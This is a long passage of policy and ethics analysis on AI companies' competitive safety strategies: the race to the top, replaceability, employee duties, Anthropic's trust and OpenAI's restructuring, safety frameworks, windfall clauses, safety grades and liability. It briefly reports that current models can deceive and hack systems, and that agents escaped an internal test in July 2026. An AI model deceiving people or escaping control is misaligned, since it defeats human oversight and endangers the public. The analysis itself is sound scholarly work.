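Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour, which the usual replaceability argument treats as fixed. He calls this a race to the top. The company has to show that responsible practices are possible, then use the market to push others into adopting them. He says the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

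Amodei describes several ways Anthropic's safety work could influence other AI companies. They can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Detailed public reports on risk can help society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some good practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

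Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly, but that its record still supports the strategy.

His evidence about hiring is his own recollection, and he calls the practice only "X", so readers can't check whether a particular company changed its behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the results are usually good, but he points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice. A rival that hears this from them could then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Companies may also compete on the safety measures that applicants notice and neglect the others.

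Other evidence comes from the order in which companies acted. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra that September. Anthropic went first both times, as the race to the top predicts. But governments were also asking companies for safety policies in 2023, and OpenAI had worrying test results for Astra.

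The clearest case of one company's example influencing another involves embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Soon after Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to them, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's example therefore very probably had some effect on the agreements OpenAI later signed. The size of that effect is harder to judge because OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in.

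Safety practices may spread more easily when they require little sacrifice. A company can publish a framework or admit six assessors without falling behind its competitors. Giving up several months of progress is a much larger sacrifice, and when Amodei called for a slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need one.

### When taking part lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers shows when a race to the top reduces risk. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it takes part, its influence on its rivals would cut the chance to 15%, but its presence would also make everyone move faster, leaving less time for safety research. Taking part lowers the risk only if this extra speed adds less than 5 percentage points. An extra 3 points would bring the chance to 18%, while an extra 7 would bring it to 22%, higher than if the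 company had stayed out.

Each of these numbers combines several guesses. The 5-point reduction could come from a 50% chance that rivals copy a practice that would reduce the risk by 10 points. The risk added by moving faster depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives and how much risk each lost month adds. If each lost month adds half a point, bringing dangerous AI forward by ten months would cancel the 5-point reduction, as would two and a half months at 2 points each.

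| What the argument needs | What outsiders can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The risk if the company stays out | Accidents and test results so far | The chance of an unprecedented disaster in a world without the company |
| How much its influence reduces the risk | Which practices rivals adopted, and when | Whether they would have adopted them anyway, and how much safer they are as a result |
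| How much sooner dangerous AI arrives | Release dates, spending and test scores | When the same abilities would have appeared without the company |
| How much risk each lost month adds | Very little | How much useful safety research people would have done in that month |

Forecasters can estimate some of this with models. The AI Futures Project has projected how far various waiting periods would postpone the automation of AI research. It could similarly estimate how much a company's presence brings that date forward, but its projections already have wide uncertainty, and it would also have to imagine the industry's history without the company.

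Two people could therefore agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer. One might think its influence did more good than its speed did harm, while the other thinks the opposite. Amodei may be right that the strategy works, but a record of good practices and forgone revenue can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the rest of the field would otherwise have done.

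The comparison also depends on which decision the company faces. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the alternative to starting the company was a world without it. If Anthropic closed now, many of its staff and much of its computing capacity would probably go to competitors, so closing might do less good than never starting. Even if the company has a good reason to exist, that doesn't justify releasing a particular model this month. Each release needs its own comparison, and the company can usually test a model for longer without closing.

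A company can also take part without leading. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Suppose the company in the example leads, and its influence lowers the risk by 5 points while the speed it adds raises the risk by 4, for a net reduction of 1. If it stayed slightly behind the leader, its influence might lower the risk by only 4 points, but it might add just 1 point of risk, for a net reduction of 3. In that case, the company was right to join the race but should not have tried to lead it.

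### The critics of taking part

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing towards both safer practices and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and that this encourages its rivals to do the same. He calls this a bad trade-off because he considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". If he's right, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and the risk would barely fall. In the example, full imitation might then lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 19%, and 1 extra percentage point of risk from faster development would cancel the gain. Mowshowitz accepts that developers' choices make a large difference to risk, and that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same methods will be enough for much more capable ones.

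Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also thinks the race to the top aims too low. He writes that the main goal should be to prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. He proposes a pause for the US as a whole, so his proposal doesn't directly require one company to stop alone. But it suggests that a leading company could also use its influence to make a general halt more likely.

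Stopping could be the better choice even if it is unlikely to lead to a general halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful company can lower the risk from 20% to 18% by taking part. If it stops instead, the risk falls to 2% if its example leads to a general halt and stays at 20% if it doesn't. Stopping is then better if the chance of a general halt is more than about one in nine. A reader who thinks rivals would just hire the company's staff may put that chance near zero.

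Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to a company deciding such questions at all. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and still preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for caution. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

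Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and backs the requirement with large fines. He predicts that an AI evaluator with the same skills as Anthropic's staff but a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

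Karpf overstates how far Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The essay Karpf criticises, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calls on governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei went further and outlined legislation. However, Karpf's objection to letting a company shape its own rules also applies to laws the company proposes. Lifland expects governments to face difficult and contested decisions about which models to block, but he would still trust them more than companies to weigh the risks and benefits of the companies' own work.

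Some people think that nobody should take part. Glover discusses a version of this view that he names after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover replies, as he does about George, that a person may keep his own hands clean while leaving other people worse off. He also thinks this view depends on a doubtful distinction between causing harm and deliberately letting it happen.

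Häggström's complaint that nobody asked the people at risk is a better argument against all frontier AI work than the wish to keep one's own hands clean. The nineteen captives whom Jim could save would surely want him to accept the soldiers' offer, but the public has never told Anthropic that it would rather have another careful competitor. MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs may not cover this work either. He excludes careers that he calls reprehensible, such as that of a hit man, because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe as high as Amodei did in 2023 could reasonably think that building such systems is morally closer to those careers than to oil engineering.

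AI developers don't intend the harm, though, and many of them think the danger is far smaller. If everyone with scruples left, the remaining staff would be less likely to object to a reckless release. The argument therefore gives people a good reason to refuse such work, but it doesn't prove that everyone who accepts it acts wrongly. Those who take part expose others to the danger, so they should have to show that their presence helps.

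The history of AI companies is a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to be the careful one. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Several senior staff then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral, in which each person's act makes others more likely to act in the same way. He rejects the question "What if everyone did that?" because not everyone may do it. But if one careful company's entry encourages the next, the added competition is a consequence of the first company's decision. Suppose three companies in the example each expected to lower the risk by 2 percentage points but instead raised it by 2. Together they would raise it from 20% to 26%.

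### When holding back does harm

The opposite criticism is that holding back also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. If AI speeds up medicine, a company that never builds it also leaves some people who might have lived to die. A careful company that withdraws may also strengthen authoritarian states if they are its closest competitors.

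Amodei also argues that early restraint would have achieved little. He says that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too limited for researchers to learn much about how more capable ones might go wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and break into computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

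This is a serious argument against stopping too soon, and it is consistent with Bostrom's case for a late pause. It also suits companies that want to keep building, because they can always say that the next model will teach them more. Time can be useful for more than experiments on models. Amodei himself says that a slower pace would allow more public deliberation, and governments could have used time in 2023 for that too.

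A company can also claim that its restraint weakens the race to the top, since every delayed product reduces the revenue that keeps it at the frontier, where it has the most influence. If it always followed that reasoning, it would never hold anything back, and it would have no good practice for others to copy. Amodei doesn't take the argument that far, since he cites Anthropic's lost revenue as evidence that the strategy is sincere.

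If Clément Delangue is right that the gravest risk is close to zero, there is little reason for either a race to the top or a call to abstain, and a company needs no special defence for building AI.

### Excuse, justification and reduced duty

A company that blames competition for its conduct could be making any of three claims. It could be offering an excuse, admitting that it did wrong but saying it deserves little blame, like a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the supplier mislabelled the bottle. It could be offering a justification, claiming that it did the right thing in the circumstances, like a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. Or it could be saying that its duty was smaller from the start, just as a bystander owes a drowning swimmer less in a violent sea than in a calm pool.

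Competition is a poor excuse for the leading AI companies. They can't plead ignorance, because their leaders have described both the danger and the race for years. A company with more than $100 billion at its disposal can survive a delay, so its rivals haven't left it without a choice. These companies also chose to enter the race. English courts refuse the defence of duress to a person who freely joins a violent gang and should have foreseen that its members would threaten him. A company that enters a race it has called dangerous is in a similar position when it later complains of the pressure. A small company close to bankruptcy has a better excuse, but that doesn't reduce the danger to other people.

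Competition can justify a company's decision to build, because a careful company may lower the risk. But this justification depends on facts, so the company has to offer evidence of who would otherwise have built the system, how soon, and how much worse the result would have been. The evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is greater. The company also has to consider the alternatives, including a slower pace.

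Someone who acts justifiably can still owe compensation for the harm they cause. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage. Similarly, if a company releases a risky model to keep customers from a more dangerous one, and its model then hurts someone, the victim has a claim to compensation, because the benefit to everyone else is no reason for the victim to bear the loss.

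Competition can also reduce a duty, but only the part that depends on other companies. A company that would slow down as part of a general agreement may not have to slow down as much alone, since it would give up more and achieve less. Its duty to test a model before release doesn't shrink in this way.

### When rivals will not follow

How much good a company does by slowing down alone depends on how its rivals respond. In Gan's model, one company's slowdown does some good because its rivals ease off a little too. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that stops can do little if its rival is determined to keep racing. A company that refuses to slow down on the grounds that restraint is futile should therefore say how it expects its rivals to react, and why.

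A company can also take a middle course and offer to restrain itself if its rivals do. It might promise, for example, to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research if two named rivals do the same. The company loses little by offering, because it has to wait only if the others do. If the rivals refuse, the public learns which ones did, and those rivals can less easily blame competition for their conduct. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support, so a company may need official approval before it negotiates.

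A company can also take less demanding steps without waiting for others, such as Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period. Lifland values the trial partly as practice in a technique that the whole industry may need later. Such a step also gives rivals something specific to match.

A company that uses its influence on rivals to justify extra speed should say in advance what would prove it wrong. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic lost its belief in safe AI is important, but the company's leaders have strong financial reasons to keep that belief. A firmer promise would name the practices Anthropic expects its rivals to copy, and by when, and would let outsiders judge the results. If few of those practices had spread by the stated dates, Anthropic would have to lower its estimate of its influence and could justify less extra speed.

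Some conduct is wrong even if every competitor does it. The death-camp guard in Glover's example has no defence even if others were waiting to take his job. Likewise, an AI company that hides a serious danger from the public or falsifies a safety test can't defend itself by saying a competitor would have done the same.

### What employees owe

An engineer at an AI company can use the replaceability argument on a smaller scale, since the company would fill her job if she resigned. MacAskill illustrates the idea with a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. Similarly, an engineer who builds more capable models may add little to the danger if the next applicant is almost as good. But a safety researcher may also add little protection for the same reason, so people who use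 the argument to excuse work on capabilities can't ignore it when they take credit for work on safety.

The argument is weakest for the people companies most want to hire. Karpf reports that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company would be unlikely to pay so much if the next candidate were nearly as good, so someone who accepts such an offer has evidence that she is hard to replace and that the work would go more slowly without her.

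Sharing the work among thousands of people doesn't remove their responsibility either, as the example of the bandits' beans shows, but some people bear more of it than others. Responsibility depends on what a person knows, how directly she contributes and what power she has to change the outcome. An executive who sets a release date is more responsible than an engineer who carries out the plan, and the engineer is more responsible than a receptionist.

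People have some good reasons to stay at an AI company, since they can notice a problem early, object before a release and do safety work that needs access to the newest models. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, while Jacob Coxon left over similar fears. Either decision can be reasonable, depending on the person's job and whether the company listens. A senior researcher whose warnings have changed decisions has a stronger reason to stay than one whose managers have ignored her for two years.

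A person who leaves can also use her talent in other work, such as testing models for a nonprofit or a government. Glover's point about influence matters here because a refusal affects other people only if they know about it. Someone who resigns over safety does more good by explaining what went wrong, as far as she can without helping attackers, than by leaving quietly or issuing a general warning. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, for example, gave outsiders something specific to ask OpenAI about.

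Whether they stay or leave, employees shouldn't take part in deception. A tester can refuse to sign a safety report she knows to be false, even if a colleague will sign it an hour later. If she refuses openly, the colleague will at least know that someone objected. An employee who thinks a release would expose people to serious danger should also raise it inside the company and, if managers ignore her, with the board or a regulator. She may lose her job and her shares, and that risk is a better excuse for silence from a junior employee with a family to support than from a colleague who has already sold shares worth millions.

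Working somewhere can also change a person's views. MacAskill warns that idealists who take lucrative jobs may gradually adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money they had planned to give away. He suggests they announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding promise to donate. An AI researcher who stays to make the company safer could similarly write down what would make her resign and give the list to a friend outside the industry.

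## Company structures and written promises meant to protect safety

An employee who warns her board about a dangerous release needs directors who are free to act on the warning. Some AI companies have tried to give directors that freedom by writing a public purpose into their legal structure, or by giving votes to people who don't profit from sales. These companies have also published promises about when they would hold back. Such structures and promises protect people only if someone has both the power and a reason to enforce them.

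### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic (2026) states its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

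Delaware law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve. In the earlier example, a board could probably defend either the early release or the six extra weeks of testing. The status protects directors who want to be careful but puts little pressure on other directors to do the same.

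Directors of ordinary companies also have a lot of freedom. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith, and a board can usually justify a safety delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Public benefit status matters more when a precaution protects the public but leaves shareholders permanently worse off, or when the company is for sale. An ordinary Delaware board that has decided to sell control for cash must generally get the best price, while a public benefit corporation's board may accept less from a more careful buyer.

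Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum stake. In a listed company, those who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so many investors could bring a case. OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so its shareholders need the full 2%. But people who bought shares to make money seldom sue a company for pursuing profit too hard. Hugging Face's users could not sue on this ground.

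The status does give a careful board some protection from investors. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Those who bought shares after that warning would struggle to object to a delay.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024. Delaware's default rule lets a board drop the status if it has a majority of shareholder votes.

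### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a check on how it develops and uses AI. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic pays them for their work but says they own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, and the trust's single share lets it choose most of the board.

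| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General shareholder matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| A | Investors, including the public | The same general matters, with the other 49.9% |
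| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can settle a general vote. Their voting power doesn't shrink when they sell shares or when Anthropic issues new ones. WGCU reports that they sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $2 billion, in the stock market listing. But a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. The special voting power begins to lapse once only two founders or their successors remain.

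The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei or stop a release. It has to act through its four directors, whom it can replace and who can outvote the other three. The founders cannot remove those four in an ordinary vote, but according to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Employees' voting power on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

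In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written before the listing, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. But the agreement governing the trust was not public, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Such an override can be defended because someone has to be able to correct trustees who appoint one another and choose badly, but it gives the final decision to the shareholders the trust is supposed to check.

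Vacancies also weaken the trust. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that it had three trustees instead of its usual five. One trustee had just left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. By early October, one of the trust's four seats on the board was also vacant, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the rules then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The trust therefore lacked its board majority for a time, although it could have restored it by filling the seat.

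KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. thezvi considers the trust good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. General experience helps directors judge whether managers are being honest with them, but a director who cannot assess a technical safety report will still depend on those managers to explain it.

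The structure prevents outside investors from forcing a faster release or taking over the company by buying its shares, but it does less to restrain the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Even founders whom investors cannot overrule still need revenue to pay for computing.

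### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive.

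OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could take most of the company's value with them if they left. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would face the same threat if it opposed a popular chief executive.

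In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. That October, it completed a different restructuring, which removed the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the operating company, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and kept the right to appoint and remove all of its directors.

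The two attorneys general let this go ahead on conditions, several of which concern safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- A committee of the Foundation can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the Foundation's directors had to be off it too.
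- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

The rule about the mission is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which only requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. In the earlier example, directors who followed the mission rule could not count the $100 million the company would earn from early release. They would compare the expected damage only with the public's benefit from getting the model sooner.

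An attorney general, who holds no shares in the company, can also enforce the terms by taking a charity to court. California's Rob Bonta, who negotiated his state's terms, has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On paper, OpenAI's foundation seems to matter more than Anthropic's public benefit status, although Axios said the opposite in June. OpenAI Group has the same status, and its foundation also appoints the whole board under terms that public officials set.

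The arrangement fails where people oversee themselves. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board. The power to halt a release also did not help in July 2026, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. OpenAI accused him of trying to hobble a competitor. In March 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before a trial, and OpenAI completed it while the case was still open. The safety conditions therefore came from the attorneys general, not from Musk. A donor who owns a rival AI company has a conflict of interest in enforcing a charity's mission, which is one reason the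 law mostly gives that job to public officials.

### AI inside ordinary companies

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta develops its own models, and SpaceX now owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). None of these three companies has a public purpose that its directors must weigh against profit, or a trust that appoints its board.

Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have powerful founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June, according to Weinberg and Pau. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Outside shareholders cannot force any of these companies to hurry. Anthropic is also protected from investors, but unlike these companies, it has a board majority that the founders don't choose and needs four founders to agree, whereas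 Meta needs only one.

Limiting shareholders' power can also make a company less safe. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Zuckerberg's votes had allowed him to ignore those shareholders.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, until Google ended the talks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says it remains unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

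### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks also include promises about particular dangers. A framework that accounts for competition has to state whether those promises still hold if a rival goes ahead with a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

| Framework | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | What the company says it will do in that case |
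|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | It could loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state | Consult governments first |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | It might lower the safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead | Publish regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry |
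| OpenAI (April 2025) | It may lower its safeguards once it has confirmed what the rival did | Admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | It leaves this to its own judgement |

Anthropic moved furthest from its original promise, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Its 2026 policy, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, makes the replaceability argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

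Gan's race model gives the argument some support, since slowing down alone achieves much less in it than a common rule would. But slowing down alone still reduces the risk considerably, and that is a large reduction to forgo because others won't follow. Anthropic could also say that a modest promise it means to keep is more honest than an absolute one it expects to break.

The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, which they called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

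The timing supports the critics. A pledge to pause demanded almost nothing in 2023, when no model came near the limits it described. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and in April announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A promise that lapses as it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection. In Anthropic's defence, it restricted Mythos, and in November it postponed a training run while its rivals carried on, so it has sometimes done more for safety than it promised.

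OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted of those in force, but it too has a weakness. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8, 8 and 3. If the company rated 3 releases a dangerous model, each of the others could weaken its safeguards to a 4 and still be more protective than that rival, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk should prevent this, but each company could claim, like Glover's bandits, that its own contribution was too small to matter.

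The companies also decide for themselves whether the conditions apply. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews whether safeguards are good enough, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. At Anthropic, version 2 of the policy required the board to approve any changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This structure did not prevent the company from dropping its best-known pledge, though the trustees may have found the case for dropping it convincing.

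A safety promise that depends on rivals' behaviour can commit a company to more care, as when it offers to wait if its rivals also wait. Most of the clauses in the table instead let a company take less care if a rival is careless.

The companies' general calls for restraint are closer to an offer but too vague to test. By early summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, the slowdown or pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

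### Sharing the prize in advance

Safety frameworks are meant to keep a company careful despite the pressure to win. A windfall clause, a pledge to share extreme profits, would reduce that pressure. In the race model, such a pledge lowered enmity. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

Bova and colleagues' formulas show why a company might sign such a pledge. In the earlier example, pledging half of any windfall to causes that the companies value fairly highly raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.72, its expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the laggard's expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.47. Both do better, even though the winner gives half the money away, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

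A company that signed the clause alone would give up money without making its rivals race less aggressively. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company risks being the only donor. They find that signing pays best when the race is most dangerous, and that companies in their model rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

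The result depends on where the money goes. If the companies thought donations to the chosen causes were as bad as a disaster, the pledge would leave the safety level at 0.4 and halve both payoffs. A windfall clause therefore needs to fund causes that all the rivals care about. It also addresses only the desire for money. Founders who fear that a competitor will control AI, as OpenAI's founders feared Google and then Musk would, would not be reassured by that competitor's promise to donate the profits.

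Some existing arrangements resemble weak windfall clauses. Anthropic's founders, who together own about 10% of the company, have pledged 80% of their shares, or roughly 8% of the company, to charity. If the winner of the race were certain to give away 8% of the prize, the leader's safety level in the example would rise only from 0.4 to 0.43. At 26%, the share the OpenAI Foundation received in the restructuring, the safety level would reach 0.51. OpenAI's old profit cap was closer to the original idea because it would have sent most of an enormous gain to the nonprofit.

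A windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits, was probably easier to ask for when companies hardly expected to make such profits. Investors have now valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a new pledge would give away profits that those investors have already paid for. Anthropic's founders could still outvote the investors, and its status as a public benefit corporation would help it defend the decision.

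### Grading the companies from outside

Companies mostly enforce their own safety promises, so outsiders have tried to make breaking them embarrassing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says its index aims to put pressure on companies' reputations to counter incentives that may reward profit over safety. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies.

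| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
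| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American school grades. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and does not reveal how any one expert graded.

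Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 points below the line for a C+. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much harder to dismiss. The evidence also stops before the July break-in and the pauses that followed, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI or Anthropic behaved afterwards.

Anthropic ranks first on governance and xAI is among the companies that failed, but these grades are limited evidence about the structures described above. Only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Meta, for example, lost credit for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it, even though its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable.

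Sceptics can also fairly question the grader. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A whole area of the grading, existential safety, covers plans for a danger that Clément Delangue thinks almost non-existent. If he is right, Mistral lost marks because its leaders judged that danger correctly. But Mistral also failed on risk assessment, and its F for current harms covers matters such as privacy and safety tests, which don't depend on any forecast of extinction.

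The existential safety grades will most worry people who fear a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best mark, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. An overall average can hide these low grades, because good public documentation can offset a poor plan to control a company's most capable models. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information, but publishing a policy costs a company much less than postponing a model.

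## Laws, liability and agreements that would bind every company

Unlike a poor grade, which can embarrass a company, a law can impose fines or stop a release. If it applies to every competitor at once, a company that takes longer to test no longer loses customers to one that skips testing. As of December 2026, the United States has no such federal statute for frontier AI. It has lawsuits, state disclosure laws, voluntary tests and an accord without penalties.

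### Making companies pay for the damage

In the earlier example, early release was profitable because the company would pay for only a small share, *s*, of any damage, *D*. Liability law can raise that share, but no company can pay more than it has. If *W* is everything it owns plus its insurance, *s* cannot exceed *W* / *D*.

Suppose that *W* is $10 billion and the company would gain $100 million from an early release (these figures are invented). Suppose also that the early release adds a risk of two kinds of accident, and that courts always hold the company fully liable.

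| Accident | Added probability | Damage | Expected damage | Company's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million | $10 million |
| Both | | | $550 million | $60 million |

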